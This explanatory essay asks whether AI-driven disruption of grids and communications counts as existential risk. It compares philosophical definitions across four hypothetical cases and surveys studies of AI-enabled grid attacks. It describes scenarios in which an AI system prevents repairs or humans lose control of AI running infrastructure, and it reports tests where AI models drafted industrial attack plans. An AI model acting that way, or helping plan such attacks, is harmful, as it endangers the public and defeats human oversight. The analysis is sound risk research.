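# Whether infrastructure disruption by advanced AI should count as an existential risk

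## The question and four test cases

Modern societies depend on a few large technical systems, chiefly electricity grids, telephone and data networks, water supply and health services. Someone could use highly capable AI to attack these systems, an AI that helps to operate them could make a serious error, or developers could lose control of an AI that then interferes with them. Researchers disagree about how to classify the resulting harm. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An ordinary blackout is plainly not an existential risk, but it is less clear whether one that covers the world, one that lasts for years, or one that nobody can end would qualify.

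### Critical infrastructure and its dependencies

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems a society needs to function. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an essential service, meaning one crucial for vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. A US statute of 2001 limits the term to systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health and safety. US agencies divide these systems and assets into 16 sectors.

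Both definitions depend on what stops working when something breaks, which is hard to tell from a list of assets. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to compile a list of critical assets after the September 2001 attacks. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service policy report for the US Congress, says the list had 160 entries in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, and that the department's inspector general found no assurance that it included the truly critical assets. US policy has since shifted somewhat from protecting individual assets toward keeping whole functions running when assets fail. Allied bombing planners in the Second World War had also struggled to identify the most important installations, and the Axis war economy often kept going even when raids hit their targets.

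These functions also depend on one another. Drinking water pumps, phone masts, hospital equipment and home ventilators all run on electricity. Grid operators need communications to coordinate repairs, repair crews need fuel, and hospitals need water.

The blackout of April 28, 2025 in Spain and Portugal showed many of these links at once. A technical fault brought down the grid at 12:33, and 15 gigawatts of supply were lost in five seconds. *Iberia blackout* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a presentation to network engineers, lists what failed and when. Trains, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately. Mobile data lasted about two hours and voice calls about four. Some backup generators then ran out of fuel because filling stations were out of service and traffic jams had blocked the roads, so nobody could refill the tanker trucks that supplied the generators. Hospitals, the water supply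 and the cores of the data networks kept working throughout.

Dependence can also be circular. The National Academy of Engineering's *Interdependencies in Civil Infrastructure Systems* (2002) describes how, during California's electricity troubles in 2001, disruptions to fuel production and distribution sometimes cut off supplies to the power plants that were supposed to supply the fuel industry's electricity.

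A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. The Iberian phone networks went down in a cascade. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a weakness, as would happen if a power company and a phone company ran the same faulty control software. The difference affects which backups work. A generator protects a hospital against a cascade that starts in the grid, at least until the fuel runs out, but it doesn't help if its own controller has the flaw that took down the grid. AI could make common-mode failure more likely if many operators come to rely on the same few models. It could also make both kinds of failure rarer, since operators can use it to detect faults early and respond to them.

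### Four cases

Formal definitions of existential catastrophe differ in detail, but a working definition is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. A global catastrophe is very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An event can therefore be a global catastrophe, and among the worst in history, without being existential.

"Infrastructure disruption" covers too wide a range of events for a single verdict to be much use. Four imagined cases break up the range:

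- Case 1: a blackout leaves 100 million people without power for a week.
- Case 2: every continent loses power and communications for years, and a large part of the population dies. The survivors still have books, tools and skills.
- Case 3: the same loss occurs, with the same deaths, but an AI system goes on preventing repair.
- Case 4: the power stays on. People, however, can no longer direct or replace the AI systems that run it.

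The four test cases are hypothetical. Each specifies what happens but not how likely it is or what causes it, so an attack, a mistake and a loss of control could all lead to the same case.

The figures in Case 1 come from GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which estimated that an attack would have to cause roughly this much disruption to do $100 billion of economic damage. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reports that the Iberian blackout affected 60 million people and that restoring power took between six and 24 hours. Case 1 is between 12 and 47 times as large, measured in person-hours without electricity. It would be far worse than any blackout Europe has seen in decades, but most of the world would still have power and be able to send help.

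In Case 2, that outside help is unavailable. The case is severe enough to be a global catastrophe by almost any definition, but its description doesn't determine whether the survivors rebuild. Books, tools and skills make rebuilding easier to imagine. Whether they would be enough is a factual question, and the history of disasters and research on what industry needs to restart are both relevant to it.

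Case 3 starts with the same damage as Case 2, with the same death toll and the same number of ruined substations. If the two cases deserve different verdicts, the reason must be what happens afterward. Case 3 also leaves open how long the AI system blocks repairs. If it blocks them for ten years and then breaks down, the result is a longer version of Case 2.

In Case 4, hospitals are open, the water is clean, and a visitor would notice no disaster. But people have lost the ability to change how the systems work or to replace them, and they may have lost it gradually, by handing over one sensible task after another. The case belongs in the set because a test based only on physical damage would miss it, and because control over the power supply gives a good deal of control over everything that uses power.

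### Separating catastrophe from failure to recover

The cases differ in how much harm occurs and whether people can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) builds a framework around that distinction. The framework begins with three endpoints, each of which would count as existential.

Human extinction, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, is the endpoint with the simplest definition. An event that killed billions of people would not qualify if anyone survived, and human populations are widely scattered and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. An argument that a grid failure leads to extinction therefore has to include a further mechanism that affects people who were never on the grid or who manage without it.

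In an irreversible civilizational collapse, humans may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, and with it most of their long-term potential. Recovery does not require the return of present-day institutions or technology. A society that found a different route to a worthwhile future would also have recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that capacities might stay reduced for centuries while recovery remained possible, and they insist that failure to recover by some chosen date is not enough evidence that a collapse is permanent. Someone who claims permanence has to explain what prevents recovery.

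Permanent human disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen while people are numerous and prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines does not by itself count, because people can keep the right to overrule, revise or replace them. The worry is that people could lose those options while keeping formal authority, with officials still signing off on decisions they can no longer change.

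The endpoints can overlap, and events need not reach them in a set order. If Case 4 lasted forever, it would be disempowerment without a prior collapse. In Case 3, the survivors might suffer collapse and disempowerment at the same time.

Sienicki and Sienicki write about infrastructure, "Widespread failure would not by itself establish an existential outcome." An argument must also show how the disruption would lead to one of the endpoints despite the safeguards and the remaining chances of survival or restoration. This seems right, because a description of the damage that fits both Case 2 and Case 3 isn't enough to determine which of them has occurred.

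The framework then expresses the separation as a sum of probabilities:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a specified civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. The formula follows from elementary probability. The chance that both the catastrophe and an existential outcome occur is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance of an existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened. Adding the chance of an existential outcome without the catastrophe gives the total. The two multiplied quantities need not be independent, and they probably are not, because many of the institutions that prevent disasters also repair the damage.

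Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people both put the chance of a worldwide infrastructure catastrophe this century at 10 percent. One thinks humanity would fail to recover from half of such catastrophes, and the other thinks it would fail to recover from one in a thousand. They would then estimate the existential risk from such a catastrophe at 5 percent and 0.01 percent, a 500-fold difference, even though they agree about grids and cyberattacks.

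In the original, "no recovery" is shorthand for the chance of reaching at least one of the three endpoints, given the catastrophe. A society that rebuilt every power station under the permanent control of an AI system would therefore count as not having recovered. The product also includes futures in which the grid fails and humanity then dies out for an unrelated reason, even if the blackout killed nobody who would otherwise have lived. Showing that infrastructure failure *caused* the existential outcome therefore requires a causal explanation as well as the calculation.

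Defining "catastrophe" more broadly does not change the total existential risk. If Case 1 counted as a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would rise, but the probability of not recovering from one would fall, because the category would now include many events, such as blackouts, from which recovery is close to certain.

Reading the two multiplied quantities separately can also mislead. Suppose there is a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would recover and a 1 percent chance of one from which it would not. The probability of no recovery, given a catastrophe, is then 10 percent. If better-protected grids cut the first chance to 1 percent and the second to half a percent, the existential risk halves. But the probability of no recovery, given a catastrophe, rises to about 33 percent, because most of the disasters prevented were survivable. Sienicki and Sienicki warn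 about this effect in general terms, and it is a reason to distrust any measure of safety based only on how well societies recover.

None of these numbers is an estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their work as conceptual. They give no probability for catastrophe, recovery or extinction, and they do not claim to have demonstrated a complete chain of events from an AI failure to any endpoint. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it cannot show whether the risk is large or small, but it helps locate disagreements. The four cases fit into it fairly well. Case 1 adds little or nothing to the product. Cases 2 and 3 are disputes about the chance of recovery. Case 4 belongs to the part of the formula that requires no catastrophe, which an analyst considering only blackouts would leave out.

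There are three rival answers to the main question. The first is that infrastructure disruption on a large enough scale is an existential risk, because people who have lost the systems they depend on might never get them back. The second is that it is catastrophic but recoverable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, takes roughly this position when it places cyberattacks that cripple a nation's critical infrastructure among the risks that "generally don't prevent eventual recovery". The third is that disruption is an existential risk factor, which means it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. For instance, it could weaken the governments that would have to contain a war or an uncontrolled AI system.

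## What existential risk means, and what each definition says about the four cases

The choice among these answers depends partly on what "existential" means, and philosophers who work on the subject have not settled on one definition. Case 1 does not qualify under any plausible definition, but the definitions differ on Cases 2, 3 and 4. They also differ on whether an event's status depends on what people could expect at the time (*ex ante*) or on how things turned out (*ex post*).

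### Endurable and terminal risks

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002), the philosopher who introduced the concept, sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly each person is affected). Three scopes (personal, local and global) and two intensities (endurable and terminal) make a grid of six boxes. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

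A disaster is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, even if it does enormous damage. It is terminal if it kills its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. On this account, a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would be endurable on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

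Case 1 is therefore local and endurable. Case 2 is global, but terminal only if the survivors never rebuild. Bostrom thought it "not completely certain" that a collapsed civilization would arise again, since people may have used up too many of the easily reached resources a primitive society would need. But plenty of surviving information would make rebuilding easier, and the survivors in Case 2 have their books. Case 3 is terminal if the AI system never stops blocking repairs. If it breaks down after ten years, the case is endurable for the same reason as the ten-year Reich.

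Case 4 looks more like the prison sentence. Everyone is alive and fed, but they may no longer be able to live as they choose. This roughly fits Bostrom's category of "shrieks", in which an advanced civilization arises but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One example is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals.

The risk of a catastrophe also differs from the catastrophe itself, and Bostrom measured risk by the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but the test still counts as an existential risk on this view because people could not be sure of that then. By the same standard, almost any worldwide loss of infrastructure carries some existential risk, since nobody can be certain that the survivors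 would rebuild. An analyst would therefore learn very little from the label without knowing whether the probability is one in two or one in a million.

### Stagnation, flawed futures and later ruin

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extended the grid. Scope now includes "trans-generational" risks, which affect many generations, and "pan-generational" risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk must be both pan-generational and crushing, which means it threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a journal review, repeats this wording almost exactly.

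Case 2 could ruin life for many generations and still not be pan-generational in scope. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" in a passage on how soon a civilization puts its resources to good use. If that is the right scale, a thousand-year dark age after Case 2 would be a minor interruption under the definition, even though it would be very long by human standards.

The 2013 paper then divides existential risks into four classes, defined in terms of technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

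- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

If Case 2 is existential without killing everyone, it is a case of permanent stagnation. One of the three subclasses of permanent stagnation is unrecovered collapse, in which people lose much of today's economic and technological capability and never regain it. Bostrom thinks one might expect civilization to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, but he suggests three things that could prevent it. The disaster might destroy some resource that rebuilding requires, the human gene pool might degenerate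 irreversibly, or some discovery might let tiny groups bring down civilization, with no way to eradicate the knowledge. Case 2 as described includes no such obstacle, but in Case 3 the AI system itself would be one, provided that it never stops.

Plateauing is the subclass in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. A stable world regime that blocked new technology could cause it. In Case 2, if the survivors rebuild the grids, hospitals and universities of 2026 but never progress further, they have suffered permanent stagnation, even though they have recovered in the ordinary sense. A contented farming society that never industrializes again has also suffered permanent stagnation. Sienicki and Sienicki, who count any route to a worthwhile future as recovery, could judge that society differently.

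In a recurrent collapse, civilization falls and rises again in a cycle with no practical end. Bostrom argues that this needs a special kind of cause, strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It must also return each time people rebuild to a certain level, whatever their starting conditions and whatever they have learned from earlier failures. In an infrastructure version, each new civilization would run its power and communications through the same kind of vulnerable AI and lose them again. Survivors with written records would probably notice the pattern. Even a modest chance of the cycle ending adds up over time. If each cycle had a 10 percent chance of being the last, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 12 percent of such histories would still be cycling after 20 rounds. The cycle could end in technological maturity, or in unrecovered collapse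 and perhaps extinction.

Case 4 would count as plateauing if the AI systems held technology at its current level. If they reached technological maturity, it might count as a flawed realization, depending on how they used that technology. The 2013 paper defines "humanity" as intelligent life of any species that originated on Earth, which could arguably include an AI system capable of science, technology and a cumulative culture. Humans could then permanently lose control without an existential catastrophe, if the machines created a future of great value. Bostrom also gives an example that would be a catastrophe, in which machines replace people and build a rich and capable civilization but lack the consciousness to enjoy it.

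As Bostrom points out, extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive classes, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgment of value. Two people who disagree about Case 2 could in principle settle the matter by finding out what happens to the survivors, but they might still disagree about Case 4 even if they knew every fact about it. None of the four cases involves subsequent ruination, because the societies in them are all well short of technological maturity.

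### Potential, and the small chance of escape

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. "Humanity" is again a broad term. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on the book's terminology, notes that Ord sometimes writes "humanity (or our descendants)".

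Cases 2 and 3 are unrecoverable collapses if they never end. Case 4 might be a dystopia. Ord sorts dystopias into three types by who wants them, which the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists as undesired, enforced and desired. None of the people living under an undesired dystopia want it, some want an enforced one, and most or all want a desired one. Case 4 could be any of these, since everyone might regret the loss of control, a small group might profit from it and defend it, or most people might be happy. Their happiness would not by itself show that Case 4 isn't a dystopia, because people can want to live in one. But losing control does not by itself make a future nearly worthless either, and in Case 4 the hospitals are open and the water is clean. Anyone arguing that Case 4 is a dystopia would have to show what else the AI systems' control rules out.

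Words like "destruction" and "unrecoverable" suggest a yes-or-no matter, though most real collapses would leave some chance of recovery. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) raised this problem for Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it whether or not humanity later escapes. But if humanity does escape, calling it one is odd, because the loss was not permanent. Case 3 raises the same puzzle if there is, say, one chance in a hundred that the AI system will break down.

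The puzzle raises the question of what "potential" means. Greaves (2023) considers three readings in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a working paper published in *The Monist* in 2024. On the first, potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. A dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow would not reduce potential at all, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might not reduce it, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. None of the four cases would be existential on this reading.

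Alternatively, potential could be the value people should expect if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this too, arguing that many feared outcomes are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act that well. Under this definition, we would assume that the survivors in Case 2 don't fight over fuel and farmland, even though such fighting might stop them from rebuilding.

The remaining reading equates potential with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves thinks this is the best reading. If so, Ord's definition is equivalent to one that uses expected value directly, and it would be less confusing without the word "potential".

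### Expected value and actual value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed such a definition. They call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value", where value is whatever people care about and want in the world. By this definition, a regime or an AI blockade with a small chance of escape counts from the day it takes hold. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost.

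They preferred this to the simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with extinction. In their example, a totalitarian regime with no possibility of escape rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Under the simple definition, the catastrophe occurs at the eruption, although most of the damage came with the regime. Case 3 could end similarly if a crop failure killed the survivors centuries into the blockade. Greaves refines the extinction definition to cover the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but still finds it too narrow. None of the four cases meets it unless everyone dies.

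A worked example shows what the expected-value definition implies for Case 2. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the future is worth 100 if civilization continues or recovers, 5 if it collapses and never recovers, and 0 if humanity dies out immediately. Before the collapse people could expect the full 100. The direct harm of the collapse itself is left out. Then:

- With a 97 percent chance of recovery, expected value falls to 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 5 = 97.15.
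- With a 40 percent chance of recovery, it falls to 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 5 = 43.

The first collapse reduces expected value by 2.85 percent and is not existential. The second reduces it by 57 percent, so it is existential if the threshold for a "large fraction" is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent. Greaves suggests 90 percent but allows that 50 percent would also be reasonable. A collapse with recovery chance *r* reduces expected value by 95 × (1 − *r*) percent, so it passes the 50 percent threshold when *r* is below about 47 percent, and the 90 percent threshold only when *r* is below about 5 percent.

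The verdict also depends on the value of 5 given to a world that never recovers. If that world were worth 60 instead, because people led decent lives in it, no collapse could reduce the value by more than 40, and none would be existential at either threshold. So two people can agree on the chance of recovery in Case 2 but disagree on whether it is existential, because they value life without recovery differently.

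These verdicts are *ex ante*. Greaves also considers an *ex post* definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes humanity to lose a large fraction of the value of its future. This can reverse both results. If the collapse with a 40 percent chance of recovery happens and the survivors rebuild, it was existential *ex ante* (at the 50 percent threshold) but is not *ex post*, since the future is still worth 100. If the collapse with a 97 percent chance of recovery happens and the survivors never rebuild, it was not existential *ex ante* but is *ex post*, because humanity loses 95 of the 100.

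The *ex ante* definition can describe both surprises, though it applies the label to different events. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large jump in expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and an unlikely recovery that took expected value from 43 back to 100 might qualify. In the other history, something presumably went wrong after the collapse. If a war ended the rebuilding, the war was the existential catastrophe, because it took expected value from about 97 to 5. The definition is harder to apply if the rebuilding gradually stopped, because these definitions are about events and a failure to rebuild is not obviously an event.

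People living through Case 2 could not apply the *ex post* definition with certainty, because they would not know whether recovery would follow. They could still use it to describe risk. A collapse with a 40 percent chance of recovery has a 60 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe *ex post*, and one with a 97 percent chance of recovery has a 3 percent chance. For someone deciding what to prevent, the two definitions will often support the same choice.

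The *ex post* definition also counts events that lead to catastrophe only by chance. In Greaves's example, helping someone across the road changes which people are later born, and a permanent dictatorship results a century later. Under the definition, the help was an existential catastrophe. A week-long blackout would alter far more meetings and births than one road crossing, so Case 1 could qualify in the same way. Greaves finds this result arguably strange but harmless, since preventing the event might just as easily have had a terrible outcome. One could require the causal chain to be robust or predictable, but that would bring the definition close to an *ex ante* one.

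A definition could also exclude the road crossing by counting only the harm in the event itself. Greaves rejects this because nearly all the loss in an existential catastrophe comes after the event. Cases 2 and 3 would also be indistinguishable under this definition, since they differ only in what follows the initial damage.

### What it takes to bring about a loss

An event can be evidence of a disaster without causing one, and a careful definition has to keep the two apart. Greaves does this with a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

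V₀ − V_C > α × (V₀ − V_X)

V₀ is the expected value of the future given the available evidence. V_C is the expected value if event C happens, and V_X is the expected value if humanity goes extinct instantly and painlessly. The threshold α is the "large fraction". Because losses are measured against extinction, the scale of value doesn't need a natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every expected value in the worked example would leave the 57 percent unchanged.

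The difficulty is how to suppose that C happens. The standard method is conditioning, which treats C as new information and updates everything else to fit. This gives an awkward result in an example Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and AI makes it permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. If everyone else later discovers the truth, then under conditioning the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe, because the news is so bad.

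Case 4 can show the same problem, again with invented numbers. Suppose people think they have a 90 percent chance of being able to take back control of the power system and a 10 percent chance of having lost it for good. If those outcomes have values of 100 and 5, the expected value is 90.5. An audit then produces proof that the loss is permanent. Conditioning on that proof lowers the expected value to about 5, a loss of roughly 94 percent, so the audit would count as an existential catastrophe even though it didn't change who controls the grid.

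Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging. For each possible world in which C does not happen, it redistributes that world's probability among worlds in which C does happen, in proportion to how likely each would be to come about if C happened. It does not use C as evidence about its causes. An audit would not make the loss of control permanent, so the probabilities stay at 90 and 10 percent and expected value remains 90.5, although some probability now sits on worlds in which the audit's proof is misleading. The catastrophe, if there was one, was the earlier event that made the loss permanent. Greaves does not claim that the argument for imaging is conclusive, and accepts that calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to misspend resources.

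Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves leans toward evidential ones, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a person has. Evidential probabilities create a small problem. Survivors of Case 2 already know that the collapse happened, so supposing that it happened doesn't change their probabilities, and the collapse no longer seems to count as a catastrophe. One reply is to judge the collapse by the evidence people had just before it. Another is to use the chances found in ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, as President Kennedy did when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". That would require specifying which level of description counts, a complication Greaves would rather avoid.

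The definition Greaves ends up preferring requires the loss of expected value to be permanent as well as large. This excludes an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, and the world then returns to normal. The total loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it would all fall within a short period. A collapse like Case 2, with a 40 percent chance of recovery, can still count even if the survivors later rebuild, because the 60 percent chance of never recovering lowers the expected value of the year 3000 as well as that of 2030.

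Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have each suggested, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for example because some scientific settings discourage talk of value. Greaves is not persuaded that this favors a descriptive definition, though descriptive conditions can help to focus attention on the cases that matter. A descriptive definition for infrastructure might be "the world's power grids fail and never return". That would be much easier to check than a loss of expected value, but it would exclude Case 4, where the grids never fail, and include a society that found a good way to live without them.

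### How bad a global catastrophe has to be

The term "global catastrophe" is defined more loosely. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, say that it lacks a sharp definition and use it for events that do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Their rough bounds exclude a disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, turned the upper figures into an approximate working threshold, which is easier to apply but firmer than the original bounds.

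If GovAI's figure of $100 billion for a disruption the size of Case 1 is about right, the case falls in the vague range between $10 billion, which is clearly too small, and $10 trillion, which is clearly enough. But Case 1 directly affects little more than 1 percent of the world's population, so it is hard to call it global. Cases 2 and 3 far exceed the threshold on deaths alone.

A catastrophe can pass that line without being permanent. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars among past global catastrophes, and humanity recovered from all of them. Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper, drew the same distinction at a much larger scale. He thought a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of people would be terrible, but that the difference between that war and one that killed everyone was greater than the difference between that war and peace, because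 the survivors could still have a long history ahead of them. Case 2 is on the survivable side of that comparison, at least at first.

Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. This holds under their loose definition of a global catastrophe, which is broad enough to include a worldwide tyranny. It may not hold if a global catastrophe is defined by deaths or economic losses, because Case 4 could be existential even if nobody dies and the economy grows. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats the categories as distinct but overlapping. On that view, Case 2 with recovery is only a global catastrophe, Case 3 with a permanent blockade is both, and a comfortable but permanent version of Case 4 might be only existential.

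### The verdicts side by side

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that depends on facts about recovery, which for Case 4 means whether people could regain control. The expected-value row combines the 2015 definition with the later refinements. The last row gives the verdict on global catastrophe for comparison.

| Definition | Case 1: regional blackout for a week | Case 2: worldwide loss for years | Case 3: AI prevents repair | Case 4: power on, control lost |
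|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No | Only if the survivors die out | Only if the survivors die out | No, while people or comparable successors live on |
| Global and terminal (Bostrom, 2002) | No | Only if people never rebuild* | Only if the blockade never ends* | Only if control never returns and life falls far short of what was possible* |
| Four classes (Bostrom, 2013) | No | Only if humanity never reaches technological maturity* | Only if humanity never reaches technological maturity* | Only if it leads to permanent stagnation or a dismal future that nobody can put right* |
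| Destruction of potential (Ord) | No | Only if the collapse is unrecoverable* | Only if the blockade makes the collapse unrecoverable* | Only if it is an unrecoverable dystopia* |
| Loss of expected value, *ex ante* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord; Greaves) | No | Only if the chance of recovery is low enough at the time* | Yes, if the blockade is likely to be permanent* | Only if control is unlikely to return and the expected future is much worse* |
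| Loss of actual value, *ex post* (Greaves) | No, barring a freak chain of events | Only if recovery in fact fails* | Only if the blockade in fact lasts* | Only if control in fact never returns and most value is lost* |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | Probably not: the harm is regional | Yes | Yes | Not by deaths or cost; possibly by lost well-being |

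## How AI could damage infrastructure

Most of the verdicts in the table depend on what happens after the damage, whereas this section covers what could cause it. People could use AI to attack infrastructure, an AI system could act outside its instructions, or AI that operators have put in charge of infrastructure could make a mistake. Each of these has to be prevented differently. For example, fear of retaliation may deter a government from attacking, but it doesn't prevent a forecasting error.

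### What a $100 billion attack would require

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, started with $100 billion of damage and worked backward to a blackout that could cause it. In that blackout, described in Case 1, 100 million people lose power for a week. GovAI examined how attackers could use AI to cause such a blackout in the United States and what obstacles they would face. It estimates that the disruption would be about 10,000 times greater than that from any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

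The best-known of those attacks provides a rough check on GovAI's figure. In December 2015, hackers cut power to 225,000 customers of a Ukrainian electric utility for several hours, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body. If the outage lasted six hours and each customer represented two or three people, people lost about 3.4 million person-hours of electricity. In GovAI's blackout, they would lose 16.8 billion, about 5,000 times as much. That is close to GovAI's figure, given how rough the assumptions are.

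GovAI considered two pathways, in which attackers either physically damage critical grid equipment or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. In the second, they would have to keep the power out because operators start restoring it immediately, as they did in Spain and Portugal.

Neither pathway has a single narrow technical bottleneck, so AI developers can't simply test each new model for one missing skill. The main limit on attackers appears to be operational capacity, the ability to coordinate many different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The Ukrainian hackers began reconnaissance about six months before they struck. At that pace, one team working through 100 targets in turn would need about 50 years. A hundred teams could finish in six months, but each would have to stay hidden until the last one was ready.

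AI agents might do the work of those teams. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) once said that a grid attack would be difficult because it would need resources, a range of experts and months of planning, and for that reason saw hostile states as the main threat. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that skilled labor has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks and that AI is removing that limit. This does not refute GovAI, because attacks could become more common without anyone being able to time a hundred of them to coincide. But GovAI's finding is about what limits attackers, and it doesn't show that the limit will last.

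The study concludes that an AI system that enabled low-skilled people to do $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably also pose more serious risks in other domains, so this particular ability would be a poor warning sign for developers to rely on. The most capable states may already be able to do that much damage, but outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back. GovAI therefore finds it unclear how much risk AI would add by making the attack easier for them.

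*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes similar assumptions about what such attackers want. Two of its risk models cover sabotage by the most capable hacking organizations, one of a regional utility with about 500,000 customers and the other of a large part of the US grid. In both, the attackers want to do economic harm during a future crisis without provoking full-scale retaliation. Attackers with that aim would stop far short of Case 2. They might not hold back if they were already at war or thought nobody could identify them.

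GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, though still useful for understanding cyber risks to infrastructure. Attacks that do $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier and might make a better threshold. The study's figures imply a cost of about $143 per person per day without power, so $10 billion is equivalent to 10 million people losing power for a week. At the same rate, the Iberian blackout would have cost between $2 billion and $9 billion. This estimate is crude, since a long blackout probably costs more per day than a short one, but it suggests that technical faults alone can cause damage not far below $10 billion. Malware has already exceeded that amount once, though not through a blackout. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites more than $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through unpatched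 Windows computers and halted the shipping company Maersk for a week.

Other estimates for a blackout of this size are much higher. Insurance Journal describes a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which hackers leave 93 million Americans without power, at a cost of up to $1 trillion. That is up to ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people. The gap presumably comes from different assumptions about how long the power stays off and what else fails as a result.

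### Plans for attacks

AI can already do some of the planning for an attack on infrastructure. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported on tests that the cybersecurity company Frenos published in October. Frenos gave 10 AI models information about potential industrial targets and had them work out the steps needed to reach specific objectives. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models produced successful plans in about 90 percent of attempts.

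The other models did much worse. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent and the strongest American one in 5.2 percent. The open-weight results matter because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and attackers can remove its safeguards.

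Frenos sells security, so it benefits when operators worry about attacks. It also did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. The results could also understate what the models can do, because the researchers used a fairly simple setup. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that a better one could have given the models a bigger advantage. The models began with information that real attackers would have to gather for themselves, and nobody carried out the plans against a working plant. GovAI's constraint, the capacity to act against many targets together, mostly applies after the planning.

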